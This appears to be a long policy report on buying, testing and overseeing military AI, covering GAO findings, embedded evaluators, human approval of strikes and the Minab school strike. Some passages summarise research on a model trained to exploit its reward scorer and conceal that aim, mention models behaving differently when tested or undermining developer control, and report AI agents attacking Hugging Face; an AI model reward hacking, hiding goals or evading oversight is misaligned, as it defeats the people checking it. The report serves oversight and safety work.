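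Agencies also lose much of what they learn from each purchase. Officials at four agencies, including DoD, told GAO that they weren't prepared to share lessons from buying AI because their policies did not require them to collect any. If one office learns too late that its contract should have guaranteed access for testers, the next office may well make the same mistake.

### Why inspecting the finished product isn't enough

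In his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, concluded that "you can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a program called a compiler translates it into instructions for the machine. Thompson described a compromised compiler that added a back door to the login program while translating it. The compiler also added the same tampering to each new version of itself. Somebody could read every line of source code for both programs and find nothing wrong, because the fault was in the compiler that had built them.

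AI models are harder to inspect than Thompson's programs because they have no readable source code that sets out their behaviour. Developers also use existing models to write training software, produce training examples and grade new models' answers. A flaw or deliberate bias in one of those existing models could affect the new model without appearing in the files the ministry receives.

A ministry should ask for a record of the model's history that names the model the developer started from, each later round of training, the sources of the data, any AI systems that produced or graded that data, and the person who approved each step. The record matters most when the integrator has adapted somebody else's model, since the integrator may know little about how the original developer trained it.

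David A. Wheeler, a computer security researcher, showed that Thompson's problem has a partial remedy. A programmer can rebuild a suspect compiler from its source code with the help of a second, unrelated compiler and check whether the result is identical to the original. But this works only if a clean rebuild gives exactly the same result, and training a large model twice will rarely give the same weights. Retraining is also very expensive. Comparing the answers of models from different companies is a weaker substitute.

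#### What each level of access reveals

| What testers can examine | What they can learn | What they can still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | How often the system fails on the cases they try | Behaviour that none of their cases brings out, and the cause of any failure |
| Outputs and model weights | Whether the delivered model matches the approved one, and which internal patterns go with an answer | Where a tendency came from, and much of what the numbers mean |
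| All of these, plus training data and records | Which examples probably taught the tendency, and who added them | Anything that the records leave out |

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues tested how much access helps. They trained a model to exploit mistakes in the program that scores its answers during training, and not to disclose that aim. For instance, the model added chocolate to dishes where it didn't belong because it predicted that the program would give those recipes higher scores.

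Four teams then had three days to find out what was wrong with the model, without being told its aim. Three teams could examine the weights and the training data, and all three found the aim. They questioned the model, searched its training data, and in some cases used tools that break the network's internal activity into patterns that people can interpret. The fourth team could only send the model questions and read its answers, and it did not find the aim.

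One failure by one team is weak evidence that outputs alone are never enough. The three successful teams had both the weights and the data, so their success doesn't show which mattered more. All four teams knew there was something to find, unlike a ministry inspecting an ordinary product. Still, the result fits Thompson's argument and suggests that a ministry with access only to outputs shouldn't claim to have ruled out a hidden aim.

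Many military buyers are in roughly the same position as the fourth team. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) reports an Air Force complaint to GAO that industry partners' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data, algorithms or characteristics. Developers have some good reasons to withhold this material, since anyone who copies the weights can run the model, and training data may contain trade secrets. A contract can address both concerns by letting a vetted team examine the material at the developer's offices without taking copies.

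### Evaluators inside the companies

The largest developers have begun to allow something like this, though not specifically for military buyers. In September 2026, after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting "embedded" evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with access like an employee's. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged the same. In the White House accord they signed that month, both companies also promised outside assessment.

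Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why testing a model just before its release comes too late. Some of the worst dangers may arise while the company is still using the model internally, as happened with the attack on Hugging Face. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model. A model may also recognise that it is being tested, and its behaviour in the test is then a poor guide to its behaviour elsewhere.

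#### What they can see

Anthropic went first, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, had started work. Six METR employees have office space, company computers and about the same access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged documents or the model's architecture. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what it covers. Other evaluators get much less. For example, SecureBio, which is reviewing Anthropic's work on biological and chemical weapons, needs approval before it publishes.

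OpenAI followed on 16 November. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that, depending on the task, the assessors may see source code, training data, monitoring systems and saved copies of models from different stages of training.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months studying whether OpenAI's models try to undermine the company's control over them, and whether anyone would detect it. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests for deception and manipulation. Goodfire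 will analyse the internal workings of models during training.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall well short of Altman's pledge. He seems to be right. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four appeared to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee who isn't on OpenAI's approved list contacts the Apollo team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, so an engineer with a serious concern about the company might reasonably decide to say nothing.

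Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. OpenAI told the critics that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

Access is of limited use without enough time. After the attack on Hugging Face, two METR employees and a third researcher spent a total of six days investigating on site at OpenAI, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material to read that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' reports were often wrong, overconfident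 or missing important details. Apollo's six people will have four months, which is far better, but they will also have to choose what not to read.

#### Who pays, and whether they can stop anything

Anthropic says evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. METR has said in the past that it takes no payment from developers for its evaluations, though it has accepted free access to models and computing credits. It is less clear who pays for the other assessments. Goodfire is the most awkward case, because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work and mentions a news report that OpenAI had considered buying the firm for more than $5 billion. Even an evaluator that takes no money has a reason to be tactful, since both developers choose which evaluators to invite back.

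As the companies describe their role, evaluators can inspect and publish, but they can't halt a training run or block a release. A damaging report might persuade a company's board or customers to act, but only if it comes out in time. In *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, Constantin (2026) notes that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. This is reasonable for a flaw that attackers could exploit, but an army already using the model needs to know at once. Its contract should require the developer to pass on serious findings as soon as it receives them.

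These evaluators won't do the ministry's testing for it. They look for models that deceive or escape control, but a perfectly obedient model can still mistake a bus for a launcher. Anthropic doesn't share customer data with METR, so METR can't study how soldiers use Claude. The version on a military network may also differ from the ones that evaluators examine.

### Approving one version and watching it in use

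An approval should identify the exact version of the system that was tested. A product name such as "Claude" or "Maven" is not enough, because the products change often. The approval needs to list the fingerprint of the weights, the text of the system prompt, and the versions of the filters, data feeds and surrounding code. Some cloud services replace a model with a newer one under the same name, so the contract should forbid that without the ministry's consent.

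If somebody changes any item on the list, the approval should lapse until testers have looked at the change. A new sentence in the system prompt may require only a few hundred standard cases, run overnight, while new weights call for repeating the full set of tests. Even an update to the surrounding code needs some testing, as xAI found with Grok. The ministry can install an urgent security fix first and test it afterwards, as long as it keeps the old version ready to restore.

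Freezing a version also means that operators wait for improvements and known mistakes stay in place until the next round of tests. A ministry can shorten the wait by automating the standard test cases and paying enough testers, which is safer than skipping the tests.

Monitoring lets the ministry check whether the error rate from testing still holds. Suppose each day reviewers check a random 50 of the 1,000 non-launchers the detector processes. If the rate of false labels has risen to 1 per cent, they have about a 39 per cent chance of catching at least one on the first day and a 97 per cent chance within a week.

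The ministry should decide in advance what result will make it suspend the detector. For example, it could do so after two confirmed false labels in a week. If the true rate of false labels is still one in 1,000, this rule would trigger a suspension by chance in about 5 per cent of weeks. If the rate has risen to one in 100, it would trigger one in about 87 per cent of weeks. A stricter rule would catch the rise sooner but cause more needless suspensions.

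Reviewers must check a random sample of cases. If they look only at the cases operators complain about, they will miss every mistake that an operator accepted. They must also look at vehicles the detector ignored, because a missed launcher never appears in a list of alerts. For each case they need evidence of what the vehicle was, such as later photographs or a report from the ground. Such evidence is hardest to get after a strike, which may destroy it, so the unit should save the original video.

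Reviewers can also monitor the system's inputs. If the share of video shot in rain doubles, or a type of lorry that was absent from the tests starts to appear, they can order new tests before they have counted any extra errors.

### What GAO found at the Pentagon

On paper, DoD accepts much of this procedure. A 2021 memo set out six tenets of "responsible AI", which stress, among other things, department-wide oversight, verification and real-time monitoring. A 2022 plan turned them into 64 lines of work. GAO's October 2026 report is the best public evidence of what followed.

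GAO questioned officials in ten parts of the Pentagon, including the Army, Navy, Air Force, Special Operations Command and Cyber Command. Each part answered questions about one use of AI, and the uses ranged from automatic target recognition to AI agents. The survey ran from 12 June to 14 August 2025, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026).

Four of the ten officials said their project had no requirements aligned with the tenets. Seven said someone would continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment, and the other three did not know. Nine of the ten had at least begun to set up oversight bodies in their guidance, and seven had taken steps towards oversight activities.

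Six officials said their teams had identified risks in operational use, and four teams had identified none. Those four teams are more worrying, because any tool for finding targets carries risks and a competent team will have listed them. WSKG's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* presents the six officials' answers as a warning sign.

GAO says that ten cases can't show how common the problems are across the department's hundreds of uses. The officials described their own projects, so their answers may be too favourable. The figures are also more than a year old, and some of the projects were at an early stage, so their teams might reasonably not have decided yet how to monitor them. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, pointed out that the tenets come from a memo, not a formal department instruction, so the four teams without matching requirements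 had not necessarily broken a rule.

GAO's findings about staff and unfinished work are firmer because they come from the department's records and the officials in charge. The division that handles responsible AI had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, and 29 of the 64 lines of work were incomplete in April. A council meant to help the armed services share solutions did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials blamed other priorities, including guidance on generative AI. Four parts of the department told GAO that during the gap they had run into problems that working together could have eased.

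The shortage affects the most sensitive work too. According to Bot Mutiny, the Marine Corps told GAO that the department's responsible-AI tools weren't available in the classified environment, whose networks carry much of the secret intelligence and planning. In Military Times, Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology argues that operators also learn a system's limits from good testing. If so, weak testing leaves them less able to judge when to overrule it.

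GAO recommended that the department give the council a written charter and deal with the division's staffing needs. The department agreed with both recommendations but had carried out neither by 22 October. Officials had already said they were unlikely to fill the empty posts while their office was being reorganised. Seven more salaries would cost very little compared with the same office's awards to AI companies.

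## Keeping human approval meaningful during operations

Testing gives a ministry an error rate, but it doesn't show which labels will be wrong on a given day. In most military systems, the person who approves each action is responsible for catching those errors. Military Times reported that Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told the US House of Representatives' Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission in September 2026 that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control".

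### What an approver needs

The approver needs enough time to look at the evidence. In the earlier example, the drone takes twelve minutes to reach the suspected launcher. That is ample for one vehicle, but if forty other proposals arrive during the flight, the approver has less than 18 seconds for each.

The approver also needs information that didn't come through the system. The Lantos hearing opened with an example from Kirkuk in 2004, when Nick Ellison, an American squad leader, met two young men firing a machine gun from a car. He made eye contact with one, saw panic, and ordered his soldiers to hold fire. The men were celebrating their brother's wedding. Software could have correctly labelled them as armed, and that label could have led to their deaths. An approver in a headquarters can't make eye contact, but can open the raw video, request a recent satellite image or call the analyst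 who last studied the site.

Training should cover the mistakes this particular system makes. Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, told the commission that statistical AI systems can produce very different outputs after small changes in their inputs. Someone used to ordinary software might assume two nearly identical lorries will get the same label. Chapa wants specialised training for everyone who works with targeting and intelligence systems.

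Approvers need the authority to refuse, and refusing shouldn't damage their careers. If a strike goes ahead unless someone objects, an approver who is too busy to respond has in effect approved it. Refusing also shouldn't take much more work than approving. An officer who can approve with one click but must write a page to refuse will probably refuse less often than the evidence warrants.

Finally, the unit needs a record of what the system showed at the time. It should include the image, the label, any warnings, the ranked options, the software version, and whatever the approver opened before deciding. A live map changes constantly, so an investigator can't recover this from it later. Chapa warned that it may be hard to work out why a complex system made a recommendation, but a record of the screen at least shows what the approver could have known. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International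 USA has proposed that the department's annual reports on civilian casualties disclose any role AI played, and the department would need such records to do that.

### What Directive 3000.09 covers

The Pentagon's best-known rule on human judgement is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which it issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. The directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment", but it doesn't define "appropriate" or require a person to approve every attack.

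The 2023 version also requires testers to try a weapon in realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must finish its attack within the time and area that its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or seek further instructions. Trained operators must be able to understand its controls, see what state it is in and follow clear procedures for switching it on and off. If a weapon can select and attack targets without further human action, senior officials normally review it before formal development and again before the armed forces receive it. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review if there is an urgent military need. Some crew-supervised defensive systems, such as those that shoot down missiles approaching a ship, don't need the review.

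These conditions suit a machine that carries out attacks, whereas Maven ranks and displays targets for a person to choose from. The directive classes a weapon as semi-autonomous if it attacks only targets that an operator has selected, and such weapons normally avoid the senior review. This holds even if software found the target, ranked it first and recommended the weapon. So a unit could comply fully with the directive even if its approvers accepted everything the software proposed.

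The department has to rewrite the 2023 text, so it is unclear how long it will last. Military Times still described the 2023 requirements in the present tense in its report on the September hearing, but anyone who relies on them should check that they remain in force.

Other rules apply to a strike whatever software is used. Under the law of war, attackers must do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. Pentagon Instruction 3000.17, issued in December 2023, sets out how the department should prevent civilian harm and respond to it. These rules cover the use of Maven better than Directive 3000.09 does, but they need staff to carry them out.

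### How well people check software

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that call for human oversight. Some restrict decisions made solely by software, some require that officials be free to overrule it, and some require "meaningful" human involvement. Green compared the policies with research on how people use algorithmic advice. He concluded that people mostly can't provide the oversight the policies expect, because they struggle to judge the advice and often follow it when it is bad or reject it when it is good. He also argued that such policies can do harm, since an agency can defend faulty software by pointing to the person who checks it. He proposed that agencies be required to show evidence that their form of oversight works before they adopt the software.

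Much of the research Green drew on concerns civilian decisions, such as whether a judge should release a defendant before trial. A general might also reply that a weak human check is better than none. That may be true, but Green still asks for evidence, which a unit could gather fairly cheaply by testing its own approvers.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, on a more military task. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft in a picture was friendly or hostile. A supposed teammate then gave advice, and they could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied whether the teammate was an AI or a human analyst, whether it had been extensively tested or was still in training, and whether its advice was correct.

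Participants changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds in which they received advice. When the adviser was an AI, people with the least background in AI switched an estimated 20 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for those with a moderate background and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. But the advice was sometimes right, and participants often had good reason to accept it, since they had correctly identified on average only 2.65 of five practice aircraft, barely better than guessing.

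Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier study. The cadets switched 14 per cent of the time and the civilians 23 per cent. Cadets were nearly twice as likely to switch when the adviser had supposedly been extensively tested, but whether the adviser was an AI or a person made little difference. In the easier rounds, where participants could verify the answer, the civilians followed wrong AI advice in 9 per cent of the trials analysed. Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets were less prone to this error.

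They suggest that military education may be the reason but say they can't prove it. The cadets were also better at the task, getting 77 per cent of the practice aircraft right compared with 52 per cent for the civilians. People who can identify an aircraft themselves need less advice. The two groups also took the test three years apart. And a cadet taking a twelve-minute survey is working under very different conditions from an officer ten hours into a wartime shift.

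Both experiments probably understate how much operators defer to software, because participants gave their own answer before they received any advice. A Maven operator sees the yellow box first and may never form a separate opinion. In a sample of cases, a unit could hide the software's label until the analyst has entered their own.

Officials don't always trust software too readily. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2022), Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested 1,345 Dutch civil servants and found no sign that they followed an algorithm more readily than a human expert. But the test came soon after a national scandal in which the authorities, relying partly on an algorithm, had wrongly accused parents of benefit fraud, so the civil servants may have been unusually wary.

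Better software can make its users less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people made more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Someone who has seen 500 correct labels in a row has little reason to check the next one carefully. A ministry therefore can't assume that an approver who caught 80 per cent of an old system's errors will catch the same share of a more accurate system's errors.

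People can also make deadly mistakes by trusting a machine too little. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner after rejecting correct information from the ship's own combat system. In 2003, by contrast, operators usually left Patriot missile batteries on their automatic settings, and the batteries killed three people in two accidents after automated systems misidentified friendly aircraft. Operators need to know when the system is reliable, because simply telling them to be more sceptical might have helped prevent the Patriot accidents but might also have made the Vincennes mistake more likely.

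### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, while it was in session. Drop Site News counted at least 156 dead, including 120 children and 26 teachers, according to WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026). Bloomberg reports more than 150, including at least 123 children. UN and Iranian officials put the total at 168 or more. A senators' letter of 13 July, released by Senator Schiff's office (2026), cites reports of at least 175. By each of these counts, most of the dead were children.

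#### What is reasonably well established

Weapons analysts identified fragments from the site as parts of a Tomahawk missile, which Iran does not possess, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*. President Trump at first suggested Iran was responsible, and the United States still hasn't publicly accepted responsibility. But The New York Times, The Washington Post and NPR each reported, from their own sources, that a preliminary military inquiry had pointed to US forces.

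The school's site was once part of a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Analyses of satellite images differ slightly on when walls and separate entrances cut the school off from the base, but all date the separation to before the end of 2017. The Washington Post's analysis, carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), dates the wall to 2015. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls and a football pitch, and the school had its own website. According to Just Security, the US Defense Intelligence Agency still labelled the building a military target because of its former use.

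Maven's importance to the wider campaign is also well documented. Senior US officials said the Pentagon used it to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons (Klare, 2026, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*). Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US Central Command (Centcom), said that people kept final authority over what to attack and when. No public evidence shows that an AI system decided to attack the school.

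#### What unnamed officials say

The more detailed account is a Bloomberg investigation, which the Los Angeles Times carried as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (Los Angeles Times, 2026). It relies on anonymous officials involved in the Pentagon's unpublished inquiry, so outsiders can't check how well they summarised its findings.

According to these officials, an analyst noticed as early as 2019 that the site had changed, but recorded this in a system that wasn't connected to the main targeting database, so the old label remained. In late February 2026 the administration demanded an overwhelming opening attack, and the site's record went into Maven with those of other possible targets. Maven helped cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to minutes, but that doesn't show how long any approver spent on the school.

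The site then went through several human reviews, and according to The New Indian Express, the reviewers remained highly confident that it was military. Reviews that depend on the same old record are likely to fail together, as are alarms that depend on the same satellite feed.

Some Centcom staff reportedly relied too heavily on Maven because they expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. The officials could not explain this expectation. Palantir replied that neither the data nor the job of spotting flaws in the intelligence was its responsibility, and that no evidence put the blame on its software. Two people familiar with the contracts told Bloomberg that the government is mainly responsible for data quality, but that users of such tools often develop expectations that differ from the contract. After the strike, Palantir added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind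 a target and flags inconsistencies.

Palantir's reply may be a correct reading of its contract, but it doesn't help an approver who thinks the software has already checked the age of a record. Before a system goes into use, the integrator should tell operators in writing which checks the system doesn't perform. The screen should also show the date of the newest evidence about each site, so that an approver who sees "military compound, last verified 2014" has a reason to ask whether the label is still correct.

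A different account suggests that a better warning might not have been enough. Three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials ignored them for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). It is not clear whether the alerts appeared in Maven or elsewhere in the system. Screen records could show whether operators saw warnings and dismissed them. If they saw none, adding one could prevent a similar mistake. If they dismissed many to keep up with the schedule, the commander has to change the schedule or make the warning harder to bypass.

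According to NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*, The New York Times reported in June that targeting officials had used seven-year-old satellite images that did not show the school. That is hard to reconcile with the commercial image from 2018, which shows the pitch and the painted walls. The officials' images might have been older than reported or less clear, or perhaps nobody who viewed them was looking for a school.

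#### How much the software mattered

In March, some officials told The New York Times (2026) that the mistake was unlikely to have resulted from new technology and probably reflected a common human error. Sources gave a similar account in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. The article adds that reviewers had little reason to doubt the target unless somebody compared new images with old ones, and that it is unclear whether anyone asked for a comparison.

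These officials are probably right that the error began with people. The label was wrong long before Maven used it, and someone planning the strike on paper from the same record could have made the same mistake. But Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) also makes a sound argument that AI carried faulty intelligence into decisions at unprecedented speed and left fewer opportunities to verify it. A planner with more time might have called the analyst who noticed the change in 2019. Nobody can know, but speed made that call less likely.

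The same technology could also have helped find the error. Experts mentioned in the Los Angeles Times article want software to compare targets with public services such as Google Maps and send anomalies to a person, according to The Decoder. This check would have been useful in Minab because it would have added evidence from outside the military database.

#### The staff who might have challenged the target

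The Pentagon had employed specialists to look for civilians near proposed targets. Under Hegseth it cut several of these teams by a combined total of about 90 per cent, and Centcom's went from ten people to one. ProPublica reports that Centcom refilled "a handful" of the posts to help with the Iran campaign. But the officials who spoke to Bloomberg said no one on the team reviewed the school site. Such reviews were routine but not required, and it is unclear whether one would have exposed the error.

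The DoD Inspector General (2026) reviewed the wider programme in May, but not the strike itself. A 2022 plan had given the department until the end of September 2025 to meet 11 objectives for preventing and responding to civilian harm. The department fully met none of them. By February 2025, seven were mostly complete and four partly complete, despite slow hiring and weak direction from senior officials. That month a senior policy official and the Army secretary proposed large cuts. Hegseth announced no decision, but offices stopped work anyway. Staff left, the steering committee stopped meeting, and the Army stopped paying for a shared data system that was due that October.

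The Army also stopped funding instructors for red-team training, which teaches people to challenge a plan's assumptions, including the identity of a target. The inspector general wrote that military commands needed clear, standard training on cognitive bias. Joint Special Operations Command had created its own course and included it in mission rehearsals, and the Joint Staff said it already shared such material with other commands. The department's policy chief rejected a recommendation to plan how the department would comply with federal law on civilian harm, and the inspector general listed the recommendations as unresolved.

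In July, The Intercept's *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026) described an unreleased Pentagon report on the department's civilian-protection centre. The centre had lost most of its staff and was developing an AI assistant to speed up its work. The assistant could help the remaining staff search more records, but if it uses the same outdated database as the targeting software, it can't provide the independent check that was missing in Minab.

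#### The UN finding and the unpublished inquiry

In September 2026 a UN fact-finding mission on Iran examined the Minab strike and a strike in Lamerd on the same day, which killed 22 people. It found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, according to Hindustan Times. It wrote that the country had "failed in its obligation to do everything feasible to verify" the target in Minab, and that this "went beyond negligence". The finding isn't binding, and "reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal conviction requires. A White House spokeswoman replied that Iran was the only party to the conflict that had committed war crimes.

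The Pentagon's own report reportedly reached senior officials in April. In October, they planned to withhold it until after the midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The department said the inquiry was still under way. A House bill would require the department to give the report to the armed services committee within 30 days of completing it, but the department could postpone that deadline by leaving the inquiry open. By early December, there was no news of a release.

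### How many reviewers a campaign needs

Suppose that each of 1,000 targets, roughly the number struck in the war's first 24 hours, needs an independent check that takes 30 minutes. That is enough to open a recent image, search public sources and write down the result. The checks would take:

1,000 × 0.5 hours = 500 person-hours

Those 500 hours of review would take about 42 people, each working a 12-hour shift without breaks. Requiring two people to check each target separately would raise the number to about 84. These are modest numbers for a force that could plan such an attack. Reviewers could also start early, because the targets are buildings and won't move. Over three days, 14 people could check every target once.

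With too few reviewers, each check becomes very short. Centcom's civilian-protection team had ten people before the cuts and one after. In one 12-hour shift, ten people would have about seven minutes for each of the 1,000 targets, while one person would have 43 seconds. The team was never supposed to check every target alone, but with so little time per target, a single specialist can't be the main safeguard in a campaign of this size.

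A commander can use review time better by sorting the targets first. Suppose 150 of 1,000 targets are near homes or have records more than two years old. Giving those two hours each and the other 850 ten minutes each takes about 442 person-hours, compared with 500 if every target gets 30 minutes, and the riskiest targets get four times as much attention. The Minab site would have qualified for the longer check for either reason. The sorting must use the date someone last verified the site, because a database may give an old record a new date whenever someone edits it.

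Surprise is the best argument for striking so many targets at once. US planners hoped to paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond, and a three-day delay might have led to American deaths. But a commander can take an unchecked target off the first day's list without delaying the whole attack, and put it back once someone has looked at it.

### Signs that approval has become a formality

A unit can often tell from its own records whether approvers are still checking. None of the signs below is proof, because each can have an innocent explanation.

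| Sign | Possible innocent explanation | How to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Approvers accept nearly everything | The system is nearly always right | Check a random sample of accepted proposals |
| Reviews last a few seconds | Another team has already checked the target | Ask for that team's evidence |
| Nobody opens the raw video or a recent image | The system displays them automatically | Look at the screen records |
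| Refusals stop when the pace rises | The targets were easier that day | Have a fresh team review some of them |
| Written reasons are nearly identical | The form offers only fixed phrases | Ask for one fact that the system did not supply |
| Superiors usually reverse refusals | The refusals were mistaken | Ask someone outside the unit to judge them |

Suppose approvers refuse two of 1,000 proposals, which would be reasonable if the system almost never made mistakes. Reviewers then examine a random 200 of the 998 accepted proposals and find errors in eight, or 4 per cent, which suggests about 40 errors among all the accepted proposals. Even if both refusals were correct, the approvers caught only two of roughly 42 errors, or about 5 per cent.

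A comparison like this requires someone to find out afterwards what each target really was. At the Lantos hearing, Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace asked to what extent the Pentagon was doing this for its thousands of strikes. GAO's survey of ten Pentagon projects gives some reason to doubt that monitoring is thorough.

Review times can be informative too. If loading the video and looking at a recent image takes at least 90 seconds but a typical review lasts 20, approvers are skipping at least one of these steps. Outsiders rarely see such figures. Early reports on Lavender, software that Israel used in Gaza to identify suspected militants, claimed that officers spent only seconds on each target. Kahn and colleagues think this was probably wrong and that the results reflected the level of confidence commanders had chosen to accept. Time-stamped records would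 help settle the question, but they would not show whether that level was justified, because approvers can carefully apply a bad rule.

A unit can also test its approvers directly. Airport security software inserts fake images of weapons into X-rays of luggage to see whether screeners notice them. A headquarters could do the same with proposals it knows to be wrong, such as a strike on a clinic that still has an old military label, as long as these stay in an exercise system that can't send orders to a weapon. An approver who normally catches 80 per cent of planted errors has about a 0.3 per cent chance of catching ten or fewer out of twenty, so a score of ten very probably means that something has changed.

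When approvers don't check proposals properly, the cause may be fatigue, poor training or an unclear screen, but often it will be the number of proposals per shift. Approvers can't lower that number themselves, but their commander can. Before an operation begins, the commander should decide how many proposals one person may handle in an hour and what happens to the rest. If the limit is six an hour, a seventh proposal should wait or go to another reviewer. If people would die because of the delay, the commander can approve it personally and record that nobody has checked it independently.

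## Giving outside bodies the power to check

If a commander records that nobody independently checked a target, the record is useful only if someone outside the chain of command can read it and act on it. Some bodies that might do this can only ask for information, while others can read secret files or order the department to stop.

### Congress

Congress has the widest powers. Its committees can subpoena documents and witnesses, it controls the department's budget, and it can write duties into the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual law on defence policy. But the majority party controls the subpoenas, so Senator Warren, who is in the minority, could ask Hegseth for the text of the AI agreements but could not make him hand it over.

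That will change on 3 January 2027, because Democrats won both chambers in November. Adam Smith, who is in line to chair the House Armed Services Committee, has said that oversight will be the top priority for the committee's Democrats, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). He wants more public testimony from senior officials and plans to examine contracts with private companies.

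Congress already uses the NDAA to keep track of autonomous weapons. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) describes a section of the fiscal 2026 act that requires the department to notify the defence committees within 30 days of issuing a waiver of Directive 3000.09. The notice must be unclassified and describe the weapon, the reason and the expected duration, though secret details can go in an annex. Earlier acts require a briefing within 30 days of any change to the directive, and annual reports until the end of 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons the department approves and deploys. But the notices arrive after the decision and don't give Congress a veto.

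Other duties in the 2026 act are weaker. The department had to set up a senior committee on advanced AI by 1 April 2026. Three months later, no public document showed whether the committee existed, and the department was not required to disclose this. The department has until June 2027 to write a standard method for assessing AI models, and until January 2028 to assess its major systems. Developers will have released many new models by then. A system counts as "major" only if it has at least 500 users a year, so the department might never apply the method to a tool that 40 people use to choose targets. Basumallik and colleagues point out that some of the most powerful systems may have very few users.

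Congress can withhold money if officials miss a deadline. The Senate's draft defense bill for 2027 also restricts some officials' travel until they meet set objectives (Field, 2026, *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*). Limits on military operations are harder to enforce. During talks on restricting the war with Iran, Senator Chris Coons attributed this difficulty to the president's constitutional power to defend the nation (The Business Times, *Shutdown talks pick up as Democrats press to limit military action*).

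Secrecy can also keep legislators from telling the public what they know. In 2011 Senator Ron Wyden warned that Americans would be angry to learn how their government had secretly interpreted a surveillance law. He couldn't say what the interpretation was, and the public learned it two years later from Edward Snowden's leaks.

### Auditors and inspectors general

GAO has a legal right to see most agency records and can sue an agency that refuses. The president can block such a suit over records of foreign intelligence work. GAO's position in court is also uncertain. In 2002 a judge dismissed its suit for records of Vice President Dick Cheney's energy task force, ruling that the head of GAO had not suffered the kind of injury needed to sue.

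GAO can't order an agency to change anything. The Defense Department agreed in October to fix the staffing problems GAO had found in its responsible-AI office, but the agreement did not oblige it to hire anyone. GAO is also slow. The results of its survey of ten AI projects took more than a year to appear, so its work is better suited to finding weak management than to catching a faulty model.

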